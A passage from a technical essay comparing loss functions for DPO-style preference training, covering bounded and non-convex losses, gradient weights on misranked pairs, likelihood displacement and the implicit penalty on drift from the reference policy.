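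A different link makes the best margin finite even on unanimous pairs. Masnadi-Shirazi (2010) argued in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision* that a robust loss should penalise large positive margins as well as large negative ones. The resulting tangent loss, (2 arctan u − 1)², has the minimum risk 4η(1 − η) and the link p = ½ + arctan u. Its best margin is tan(η − ½), which is 0.20 at η = 0.7 and 0.55 at η = 1, and the loss never exceeds (π + 1)² ≈ 17. A bounded, proper loss can therefore have a finite best margin on every pair. As with the squared loss, sufficiently large margins do not correspond to valid probabilities.

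### Finding the minimum without convexity

Gradient descent on a non-convex function may stop at a local minimum that is not the best one. On a single pair, this cannot happen with the sigmoid or Savage loss. The derivatives of their conditional risks are

- sigmoid: dC/du = (1 − 2η) · p(1 − p)
- Savage: dC/du = 2(p − η) · p(1 − p)

The first is zero only when η = ½. The second is zero only at p = η, and the risk falls towards that point from both sides.

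However, the shared factor p(1 − p) makes both curves very flat at the ends. For a pair with η = 0.9 at a margin of −10, the slope is about −0.00004 for the sigmoid loss and −0.00008 for the Savage loss, compared with −0.9 for the logistic loss. The ramp loss has zero slope at margins below −1, so a pair that has moved that far towards the rejected response stays there unless updates from other pairs move it.

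Pairs that share parameters can also create false minima. Suppose a model has one parameter, t, and three unanimous pairs, one with margin −10t and two with margin t. The total sigmoid loss is σ(10t) + 2σ(−t). Training starts at t = 0, where the slope is positive, so t decreases and settles near −0.29, where the total loss is 1.20 and the model ranks two pairs wrongly. For large positive t, the loss would approach 1, with only one pair ranked wrongly. The logistic loss, which is convex, would not improve the ranking in this case, because at its single minimum, near t = −0.21, the model ranks the same two pairs wrongly.

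Two studies of ordinary classification, neither involving a language model, suggest that the lack of convexity is tolerable. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos used the Savage loss in a boosting algorithm, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and it needed fewer iterations than three standard boosting algorithms. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on clean labels and found no significant difference in accuracy between convex and non-convex losses.

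### A general theory without convexity

Tang and colleagues require convexity in GPO. *DPO Unchained*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a general theory of DPO-style methods that does not require convexity. It replaces each of DPO's three ingredients with a wider class.

The first ingredient is the KL penalty, which the theory generalises to the excess expected loss of any proper loss for distributions over responses. Properness matters because developers may train in rounds, each starting from the policy the previous one produced. A proper loss ensures that this policy is the best starting point for the next round. The logarithmic loss gives the KL divergence and is the only option if there are more than two responses and each response's loss may depend only on its own probability.

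The second is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a rater chooses y_1 over y_2 becomes F(r(y_1) − r(y_2)), where F is any strictly increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. If the sum is below 1, the remainder is the probability that the rater abstains. With F(z) = 0.9σ(z), for example, raters abstain 10 per cent of the time. The normalising constant cancels, as in DPO.

The third is the loss, and the main theorem concerns this part. A proper loss for a forecast p needs two penalties, a(p) if y_1 wins and b(p) if y_2 wins. Honest forecasts are optimal when

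p · a′(p) + (1 − p) · b′(p) = 0

Given any strictly decreasing a, one can solve this equation for b′ and integrate to find b. This does not require convexity, and it works for any strictly increasing conversion of margins into probabilities. Any strictly decreasing function of the margin can therefore be paired with any choice model in the family. The theorem does not cover the squared loss, which rises again beyond u = 1, or the hinge and ramp losses, which have flat parts.

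This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. For the sigmoid loss, a(p) = 1 − p, and the construction gives b(p) = −log(1 − p) − p, which is unbounded above. Preference training does not use this b. Swapping the responses in a pair turns ℓ(u) into ℓ(−u), so the penalty when y_2 wins must be b(p) = a(1 − p) = p, and the best margin is then infinite, as before. For the logistic and Savage losses, the constructed b equals a(1 − p), so training does recover η. Convexity is unnecessary in both senses, but a decreasing loss is not automatically proper when raters disagree.

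The loss that *DPO Unchained* tests has the same limitation. It equals e^(−u) for u ≥ −log(a/2) and a − (a²/4)e^u below that point, where the constant a is now the ceiling. Its best margin matches that of the exponential loss, ½ log(η/(1 − η)), when η is below a²/(a² + 4), and is infinite when η is above that threshold. The threshold is 69 per cent agreement for a = 3, 90 per cent for a = 6 and 96 per cent for a = 10.

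The experiment trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, for 200 steps of eight pairs each from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Another language model then compared the AlpacaEval 2 answers of models trained on the capped loss with those of a model trained on the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the capped-loss models won 53.0 per cent of comparisons for a = 3, 54.5 per cent for a = 6 and 44.6 per cent for a = 10.

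These figures are weak evidence for a ceiling. With a = 10, the two losses differ only at margins below −1.61, so that result should have been the closest to 50 per cent, but it is the furthest away. If a gap of five points can arise by chance, so can both wins. The training setup also limited the size of each update, which reduces the effect of the exponential loss's very large gradients. The test did not include a comparison with DPO. *DPO Unchained* presents the test as a toy example and draws no firm conclusion from it.

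### Properties of the losses

The table adds the unhinged, tangent and capped exponential losses to the earlier list. The 0-1 loss counts as symmetric if its value at a tie is one half. "Proper" means that the best margin determines η when the loss for the opposite label is ℓ(−u).

| Loss | Bounded | Convex | Symmetric | Proper | Best margin, ½ < η < 1 | Best margin, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
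| 0-1 | yes | no | yes | no | any u > 0 | any u > 0 |
| Logistic (DPO) | no | yes | no | yes | log(η/(1 − η)) | ∞ |
| Squared (IPO) | no | yes | no | yes | 2η − 1 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | no | yes | no | no | 1 | any u ≥ 1 |
| Exponential | no | yes | no | yes | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | ∞ |
| Unhinged | no | yes | yes | no | ∞ | ∞ |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | yes | no | yes | no | ∞ | ∞ |
| Ramp (SymPO) | yes | no | yes | no | any u ≥ 1 | any u ≥ 1 |
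| Savage | yes | no | no | yes | log(η/(1 − η)) | ∞ |
| Tangent | yes | no | no | yes | tan(η − ½) | 0.55 |
| Capped exponential | yes | no | no | no | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) if η < a²/(a² + 4), ∞ if above | ∞ |

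## What happens when the margin is very negative

At a margin of −5, the policy has moved a long way towards the response the rater rejected. The bounded losses are close to their maximum there, while the unbounded ones are still rising as the margin falls. Training depends on the slope of the loss at that point, because gradient descent doesn't use the loss value.

### One direction, different weights

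By the chain rule, a gradient descent step on one pair is proportional to β · w(u) · g, where w(u) = −ℓ′(u) is the gradient weight and g = ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l). The loss function affects only w, which scales the step at each margin. With a single pair and very small steps, every loss therefore moves the policy along the same path through parameter space, and the losses differ only in how fast the policy moves and where it stops.

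The weights come from differentiating the losses. The logistic loss has weight σ(−u). The sigmoid loss is σ(−u), so its weight is σ(u)σ(−u). The Savage loss is the square of the sigmoid loss, so by the chain rule its weight is 2σ(u)σ(−u)².

| Loss | Gradient weight w(u) | As u → −∞ | w(0) | ℓ(−5) | w(−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | σ(−u) | tends to 1 | 0.5 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if u < 1, otherwise 0 | stays at 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
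| Squared (IPO) | 2(1 − u) | grows linearly | 2 | 36 | 12 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | grows exponentially | 1 | 148 | 148 |
| Sigmoid | σ(u)σ(−u) | vanishes like e^u | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| Savage | 2σ(u)σ(−u)² | vanishes like 2e^u | 0.25 | 0.987 | 0.0132 |
| Ramp | ½ if −1 < u < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 below −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The limits for the sigmoid and Savage losses hold because, when u is very negative, σ(u) is almost exactly e^u and σ(−u) is almost 1. With p = σ(u), the sigmoid weight is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at p = ½, or u = 0. The Savage weight is 2p(1 − p)². Its derivative with respect to p, 2(1 − p)(1 − 3p), is zero at p = ⅓, so the weight reaches its maximum of 8/27 ≈ 0.30 at u = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The Savage loss therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks slightly wrong, and almost none to pairs that it ranks very wrong.

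Multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the relative weights of the pairs matter more than their absolute size. In a batch with one pair at u = −5 and 99 pairs at u = 0, all with gradients g of equal length, the pair at u = −5 receives 60 per cent of the total weight under the exponential loss, 5.7 per cent under the squared loss, 2.0 per cent under the logistic loss and 1 per cent under the hinge loss. Its share is 0.05 per cent under the Savage loss, 0.03 per cent under the sigmoid loss and zero under the ramp loss.

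The weight seems to need to vary with the margin. Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight from DPO, which amounts to using the unhinged loss 1 − u, and found that the language model could degenerate. But a constant weight also keeps increasing margins that are already large and positive. The experiment therefore supports a weight that falls as the margin becomes large and positive, but does not settle how the weight should behave when the margin is negative.

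### Three senses of "bounded"

A loss has a bounded value if ℓ(u) stays below a ceiling however negative the margin, and a bounded gradient if w(u) does. Its gradient is redescending if w(u) falls back to zero as u goes to −∞. The logistic and hinge losses have a bounded gradient but neither of the other properties. The squared and exponential losses have none of the three, and the sigmoid, Savage and ramp losses have all three. A badly misranked pair can therefore add any amount to DPO's loss, but the factor that scales the pair's update never exceeds β, so it is misleading to describe DPO simply as unbounded.

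Bounded value and redescending gradient are related because the rise of a loss between two margins is the area under its weight. If the loss is bounded above, the total area to the left is finite, so if the weight has a limit as u → −∞, that limit must be zero. The converse is false, since the loss log(1 + (1 − u)²) has weight 2(1 − u)/(1 + (1 − u)²), which falls towards zero roughly like 2/|u|, slowly enough for the loss to grow without limit.

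There are also intermediate designs. *ROPO* (2024), a method for noisy preference data, argues that DPO's weighting may amplify the effect of wrong labels, and adds a second term to the DPO loss. Nishimori and colleagues identify this term as a sigmoid-based symmetric loss. With the plain sigmoid loss as the second term, the combined weight is

w(u) = 4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−u) · (1 + ασ(u))

where α ≥ 1 controls how cautious the weighting is and the leading fraction makes the largest weight equal to 1. For α = 6, the weight peaks near u = −0.34 and then declines, but only to 24/49 ≈ 0.49. A very bad pair thus keeps about half of the maximum weight, and the loss still grows without limit.

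### How long a misranked pair takes to recover

To see what these weights mean for training, let a single margin follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The parameters move at a rate β · w(u) · g, and the margin changes by β times the component of that movement along g, so

du/dt = β² · ‖g‖² · w(u)

If the length of g stays constant, this becomes du/dt = w(u) in a suitable unit of time. The time u takes to rise from −5 to 0 is then the integral of 1/w(u) over that interval. For the logistic loss, 1/w(u) = 1 + e^u, and the integral is 5 + 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 6.0. For the sigmoid loss, 1/w(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u), and the last term alone contributes e^5 − 1 ≈ 147.

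| Loss | Time from −5 to 0 | Time from −10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hinge | 5 | 10 |
| Logistic | 6.0 | 11 |
| Tangent | 3.4 | 22 |
| Savage | 83 | 11,000 |
| Sigmoid | 158 | 22,000 |
| Ramp | never | never |

If training stops after 20 time units, a margin that started at −5 has become positive under the logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses. It has risen only to about −4.7 under the Savage loss and about −4.9 under the sigmoid loss. Rescaling the losses so that all have the same weight at u = 0 reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. The margin then takes 13 times as long to climb from −5 under the sigmoid loss as under the logistic loss, instead of 26 times.

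The exponential loss's speed depends on the assumption that steps are tiny. With a step of 0.1 time units, its first update would move the margin from −5 to about +9.8, whereas the squared loss would move it to −3.8. In practice, developers often limit the size of each update, which removes much of the difference between these losses.

A ceiling on the loss makes some delay unavoidable. If a non-negative loss never exceeds K, its weight w averages at most K/D between −D and 0. The average of 1/w is at least the reciprocal of the average of w, so the margin takes at least D²/K time units to climb from −D to 0. With a ceiling of 1, this is 25 units from −5 and 100 units from −10. The sigmoid and Savage losses take far longer because their weights vanish exponentially. The tangent loss, Masnadi-Shirazi's bounded loss with a finite best margin, has a weight that shrinks only like 1/u². Its ceiling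 is much higher, about 17, but even after rescaling to equal weight at u = 0, it recovers from −10 about 60 times as fast as the sigmoid loss. A developer can therefore bound the loss without effectively ignoring every pair at −10.

### A wrong label or a hard pair

Whether slow recovery is good depends on whether the label is correct. If the rater clicked the wrong response, a margin of −5 means that the policy has learned the right preference from other pairs, and giving this pair little weight preserves that preference. If the label is correct, the same small weight leaves a serious mistake in place. A loss that depends only on the margin can't distinguish the two cases, because the margin is −5 in both.

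In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Their loss applies a sigmoid to β times the difference between a response's log-ratio and a reference point. They prove that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as this difference goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. They regard this as a possible advantage, since real feedback contains many errors, but warn that the model may also fail to learn difficult examples that it needs. To reduce that risk, they suggest a lower β and more epochs.

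One of their experiments compares the two weights directly by replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm, which turns the sigmoid-shaped loss into a logistic one. The sigmoid weight is σ(u) times the logistic weight, and σ(u) is close to 1 at large positive margins, so the two differ mainly at negative margins. With the logistic version, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 9.4 points lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is a sizeable advantage for the redescending weight, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The two weights also differ by a factor of two at a margin of zero, so part of the gap may come from a difference in effective learning rate.

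*FocalPO* (2025) reduces the weight of misranked pairs within DPO. It multiplies the DPO loss, −log p, by p^γ, where p = σ(u) and γ is a non-negative constant. If training treated p^γ as a fixed number at each step, γ = 1 would give exactly the sigmoid loss's weight. Differentiating the whole product gives

w(u) = p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

and the last factor is negative when p < e^(−1/γ). Below that point, gradient descent pushes the margin further down. The crossing is at u ≈ −10 for γ = 0.1 but at u ≈ −1.9 for γ = 0.5, so a large γ does more than reduce emphasis on badly misranked pairs.

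*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and uses the likelihood ½ + (w − ½)m, where m is the margin squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. For m ≥ 0 the best reliability is 1. Under suitable settings, it drops to exactly 0 once m falls below a negative threshold. A reliability of 0 turns the likelihood into (1 − m)/2, the likelihood of the opposite label, whereas the pair would have no effect at w = ½. Below the threshold, the method therefore reinforces the model's preference over the rater's, which is riskier than a vanishing weight if the label was correct.

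Other researchers want larger gradients on misranked pairs. *APLOT* (2025), a paper on training reward models, describes the strong gradient that the logistic loss keeps on hard pairs as an advantage. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that DPO gives misranked pairs too little weight and correctly ranked pairs too much. They judge the ranking by the policy's own probabilities. In the first worked example, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly by that standard, but u = 0.5, so DPO's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

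AMaPO therefore drops the reference policy and subtracts an offset from the score inside the logistic loss. The offset is large for misranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones. It helps only over a limited range of scores, because the logistic weight cannot exceed 1. An offset of 2 raises the weight of a pair with a score of 0 from 0.5 to 0.88. At a score of −5, the weight is already 0.993, so no offset can increase it noticeably.

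A badly misranked pair may also be unimportant. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs and a logistic loss without a reference policy. In the first pair, the log-probabilities are almost equal although the rewards differ by 10. In the second, the preferred response has a log-probability 50 lower and a reward only 0.01 higher. With a scale factor of 0.05, the margins are about 0 and −2.5. The paper concludes that the second pair, though trivial, can dominate the gradient, but its gradient weight is 0.92 and the first pair's is 0.50, so it gets less than twice the weight. It would get 3.5 times the weight under the squared loss and 12 times under the exponential loss. Under the sigmoid loss, the first pair would get more weight, with 0.25 against 0.07.

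The concern also depends on each pair having a single label. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, 50.2 per cent would choose the preferred response in the trivial pair, and most of the pushes from opposite labels would cancel. The average logistic push is η − σ(u), which is 0.43 for the trivial pair and 0.50 for the important one.

### Where very negative margins come from

With a reference policy, every margin starts at zero, and a pair's own gradient always raises its margin. Only updates from other pairs, or from opposite labels on the same pair, can push a margin far below zero. At β = 0.1, a margin of −5 requires the log-ratio difference to fall by 50.

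A well-fitted DPO model produces few very negative margins. If σ(u) equals the true preference probability on every pair, a label has a margin of −5 or below only when at most 0.7 per cent of raters would choose it, so such labels make up at most 0.7 per cent of the data. Very negative margins become more common when the policy is overconfident or when the labels contain errors that the model's predicted probabilities do not reflect.

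The sigmoid loss can create very negative margins by itself. On a pair with η = 0.6, DPO's best margin is 0.41, so the 40 per cent of labels that disagree with the majority have a margin of −0.41. The sigmoid loss instead keeps raising the majority's margin. When the majority's margin reaches 5, the minority's is −5, and both groups of labels have almost no weight because the sigmoid weight is the same at u and −u.

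β determines how far into the tail a given change in log-ratios takes the pair. It also multiplies the gradient, so the push on a pair is β · w(βρ). For a pair with ρ = −50, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the push 16 times as strong under the logistic loss. Under the sigmoid loss, the same change reduces the push by a factor of 3.5, because the margin moves from −0.5, near the peak of the weight, to −5. The sigmoid push on this pair is strongest at β ≈ 0.03, and at β = 1 it is about 10^(−22). A developer who raises β to keep the policy closer to the reference may therefore also stop the sigmoid loss from correcting badly misranked pairs.

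Without a reference policy, some pairs can have very negative margins from the start of training. Yang and colleagues measured the spread of initial log-odds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If those log-odds are normally distributed, a loss that multiplied them by 0.1 would start with about one pair in eight below −5. The logistic loss would act almost like a hinge loss on these pairs, whereas the sigmoid loss would give them almost no gradient.

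Averaging over tokens shrinks the initial gaps in log-probability, but the usual target offset lowers the starting margin. In SimPO with β = 10 and a total offset of 4, for example, a pair of 200-token responses with equal log-probabilities starts at a margin of −4. If the preferred response's total log-probability is 50 lower, the pair starts at −6.5. The logistic loss gives these pairs weights of 0.98 and 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, while the sigmoid loss would give them 0.018 and 0.0015. Replacing the logistic loss with a bounded one is therefore a much larger change in SimPO than in DPO, where every pair starts near the sigmoid weight's peak.

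### When both responses lose probability

A bound on the loss or its gradient limits how strongly training pushes the margin, but it does not determine whether the probability of the preferred or the rejected response changes. DPO often lowers both. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell over an entire test set. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' log-probability during successful training. The lost probability must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

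Displacement can occur with a single prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained three small models to prefer one answer to another, using ten random prompts for each pair. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mainly to harmless variants such as "yes".

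The cause lies in the shared direction g. Under gradient flow on one pair, log π(y_w) changes at the rate

β · w(u) · (‖∇log π(y_w)‖² − ∇log π(y_w) · ∇log π(y_l))

The preferred response's probability falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. The choice of loss changes only a positive weight on the update, so all the losses follow the same path on a single pair and have displaced the preferred response by the same amount when they reach the same margin. A loss that stops at u = 1, such as the hinge or the ramp, can limit displacement only by stopping earlier. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO and DPO. Their analysis covers convex losses, but the argument about the shared path also applies to bounded ones.

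To explain where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues look at the vectors that a language model uses to turn its internal state into token probabilities. Training on one pair raises the probability of tokens whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of "No", and the vector for "Yes" may happen to align with it.

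For longer responses, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) from the model's internal states. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed internal states minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum, which has the same form as the bracket above with the sign reversed. They then trained models on 512-pair subsets with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses' log-probabilities fell, and on the subsets with low scores they rose. A simple comparison of the two responses' wording did not predict the effect.

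The practical damage can be large. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferable, and used DPO to try to make two already cautious models refuse more often. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. Changing the objective by adding a supervised term for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

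Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, blame the missing pairs. For the logistic loss, the conditional risk splits into two parts:

C(η, u) = C(½, u) − (η − ½)u

Only the second part depends on which response was preferred. Because the first part needs no label, a developer could in principle compute it over all pairs of responses, including those nobody has compared. It is lowest at u = 0, so this would keep every probability near its reference value. Standard DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where raising or lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount does not change it. Guo and colleagues approximate the full version by adding one artificial response that stands for all unlabelled ones and has the probability left over from the labelled responses. This fix would not work for a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid, because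 C(½, u) is then constant.

### Bounding the rejected response instead

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The derivative is −β · w(u)/π(y_w) for the preferred response and β · w(u)/π(y_l) for the rejected one. As π(y_l) tends to zero with π(y_w) fixed, the weight w(u) shrinks in proportion to π(y_l)^β. For β < 1, the derivative for the rejected response therefore grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred response tends to zero. In a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, they saw the probabilities of preferred responses rise and then fall, as probability moved to responses outside the data.

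This problem arises at very positive margins, so capping the loss at very negative ones does not help. The sigmoid weight has the same right-hand tail as the logistic weight. The Savage weight shrinks in proportion to π(y_l)^(2β), but the loss's derivative in π(y_l) still diverges when β < ½. Even when this derivative diverges, the parameter update shrinks along with the weight as long as ∇log π(y_l) stays bounded. This is because the gradient of π(y_l) in the network's parameters is π(y_l) · ∇log π(y_l), and its factor of π(y_l) cancels the 1/π(y_l) in the derivative.

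Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, overlook this cancellation when they warn of unbounded updates, but their remedy has a sounder justification. They point out that DPO can reduce its loss to zero by removing the rejected response alone, whatever happens to the preferred one. Their method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), replaces π(y_l) in the margin with a mixture, λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), for some λ between 0 and 1. The margin becomes

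β · [log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log(λ · π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) + 1 − λ)]

The second logarithm cannot fall below log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase must come from the preferred response.

In the first worked example, the preferred response gains 2 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 3. The DPO margin is 0.5 and the BDPO margin is 0.26. If the preferred response instead loses 2 and the rejected one loses 7, the DPO margin is still 0.5, but the BDPO margin is −0.13, so the BDPO loss is higher than at the start of training.

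The BDPO margin is zero at the reference policy. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, the margin never becomes negative, so π(y_w) is always at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w). With λ = 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. This is not guaranteed for a dataset with many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

The BDPO loss is unbounded, despite its name. As π(y_w) tends to zero, the margin still goes to −∞, the loss grows without limit and the logistic weight tends to 1. BDPO and the sigmoid loss therefore address separate problems, and a developer could combine them by applying the sigmoid loss to the BDPO margin.

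Cho and colleagues compared BDPO with two other methods for keeping the probability of the preferred response from falling. DPO+NLL adds α times −log π(y_w) to the loss, which raises the coefficient of ∇log π(y_w) from β · w(u) to β · w(u) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part is at least ten times as large as the preference part. DPOP (DPO-Positive) subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference policy does. When they trained a half-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on a small sample of data, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses, while the other three methods raised the probability of the preferred one. BDPO and DPOP stayed close to the reference policy, but DPO+NLL moved far from it.

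The table gives total scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Test and model | DPO | DPOP | DPO+NLL | BDPO (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

BDPO came first each time, and it beat DPO at every λ that Cho and colleagues tried. But they ran each configuration only once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 70 per cent has a standard error of about two points. Its lead over DPO is 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the evidence that BDPO prevents displacement is stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

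## How the loss shape limits drift from the reference policy

DPO is derived from an objective with an explicit KL penalty, but the training loss has no such term. The policy stays near the reference only because of the shape of the loss at margins around zero and above, the value of β and the length of training.

### The penalty inside the loss

For a smooth loss and small ρ, as in early training, Tang and colleagues use the second-order expansion

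ℓ(βρ) ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)βρ + ½ℓ″(0)β²ρ²

Since ℓ′(0) is negative, the linear term rewards movement towards the preferred response. The quadratic term penalises movement in either direction, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. Let κ = ℓ″(0)/|ℓ′(0)|. If κ is positive, completing the square gives

ℓ(βρ) ≈ constant + |ℓ′(0)|/(2κ) · (κβρ − 1)²

IPO minimises (βρ − 1)², so near the reference policy the loss acts like IPO with κβ in place of β. By the same expansion, the log-ratio difference that minimises the conditional risk is about (2η − 1)/(κβ) when η is close to ½, so doubling κ has the same effect as doubling β. Any smooth loss whose best margin is the log-odds, such as the logistic or Savage loss, must have κ = ½. This is why halving β for IPO brings it close to DPO on pairs with η close to ½.

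For the logistic loss, the expansion is a good approximation up to about u = 1, where it gives a gradient weight of 0.25 and the true value is 0.27. At u = 2 it gives zero, but the true value is 0.12.

The split that Guo and colleagues used for the logistic risk separates the penalty from the reward exactly, at any margin, and it extends to every loss:

C(η, u) = ℓ(0) + P(u) − (2η − 1) · ½[ℓ(−u) − ℓ(u)], where P(u) = ½[ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u)] − ℓ(0)

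P does not depend on η, so it is the penalty for moving the margin to u whichever response raters prefer. The table divides P by |ℓ′(0)| so that all the losses are compared with the same initial slope, at a margin of zero.

| Loss | ℓ′(0) | ℓ″(0) | κ | Penalty at u = ±1 | Penalty at u = ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 73 |
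| Logistic (DPO) | −½ | ¼ | ½ | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| Savage | −¼ | ⅛ | ½ | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sigmoid, ramp (SymPO) | −¼, −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a loss is bounded above, so is its penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Near the reference, the Savage loss penalises drift about as strongly as DPO does, but its penalty never exceeds 1 on this scale. The hinge loss has no penalty up to a margin of 1, and its penalty increases linearly beyond that.

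The sigmoid loss is symmetric, so P is zero at every margin and κ = 0. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately ½ − βρ/4, so training raises the average log-ratio difference, and β affects only the speed. When the SymPO method of Nishimori and colleagues uses the sigmoid loss, β therefore does not set a distance from the reference policy at which training would settle.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) tested a loss with the same linear behaviour. The DPO loss, divided by β and with a constant subtracted, approaches −ρ/2 as β goes to zero. Training with this limiting loss was less stable than any run with a positive β. Kruzhilov points out that the learning rate, gradient clipping and the length of training still limit how far the policy moves.

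### What happens above the target

When all the labels on a pair agree, only the shape of the loss at positive margins limits how far the margin grows. The squared loss reduces any margin above 1 back towards 1. The hinge and ramp losses stop increasing the margin once it reaches 1. The logistic, exponential, Savage and sigmoid losses keep increasing it with a shrinking weight, and no finite margin minimises them.

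How quickly the gradient weight shrinks makes a large difference to how far the policy drifts from the reference. Suppose a margin u starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to its gradient weight. After 1,000 time units it reaches 6.9 under the logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses, but only 4.1 under the Savage loss, whose weight falls like e^(−2u) instead of e^(−u). At β = 0.1, these margins are log-ratio differences of 69 and 41, compared with 10 for the squared and hinge losses.

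Tang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the three-response problem that Azar and colleagues had used to criticise DPO. At β = 1, training with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to the top response. With the hinge, squared and truncated squared losses, the policy stayed closer to the reference. The truncated squared loss is the squared loss up to u = 1 and zero beyond it. The exact solutions give the top response a probability of 56 per cent for the squared loss and 67 per cent for the hinge and truncated squared losses.

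Tang and colleagues expect losses with shrinking weights to behave reasonably in practice, where preferences are rarely unanimous. If the majority's labels push the margin too high, the minority's labels pull it back. The margin is negative for the minority's labels, so the strength of this pull depends on the shape of the loss at negative margins, where bounded and unbounded losses differ most.

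For a pair with η = 0.8 whose margin has overshot to 5, the slope of the conditional risk is 30 under the exponential loss, 8.8 under the squared loss, 0.2 under the hinge loss and 0.19 under the logistic loss. These slopes are positive, so gradient descent reduces the margin. Under the Savage loss, which is bounded, the slope is only 0.003, although the optimal margin is the same as DPO's. Under the sigmoid loss, which is also bounded, the slope is −0.004, so the margin keeps growing. Bounding the loss therefore removes most of the gradient that would correct an overconfident policy.

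### A penalty on the wrong responses

The quadratic term averages ρ² over the pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, so even a strong penalty inside the loss is not a penalty on the KL divergence.

Tang and colleagues make the relation precise by comparing gradients. Write a(y) = log π(y)/π_ref(y), so that ρ = a(y) − a(y′). With the two responses held fixed, the gradient of ρ²/4 is

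½ · (a(y) − a(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))

Suppose y and y′ are drawn independently from the current policy π. The average of ∇log π(y) under π is zero, so the cross terms vanish and the average becomes E[a(y)∇log π(y)], which is the gradient of KL(π, π_ref). Tang and colleagues print ρ²/2, which is too large by a factor of two. Offline training averages the same quantity over responses from another source.

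A policy can drift far from the reference without incurring any penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and the dataset compares only A with B. A policy that divides the probabilities of A and B by 100 and gives the rest to C has ρ = 0 on every pair in the data, so it incurs no penalty under any loss. Its KL divergence from the reference is 6.8, and would be larger if C were rarer under the reference.

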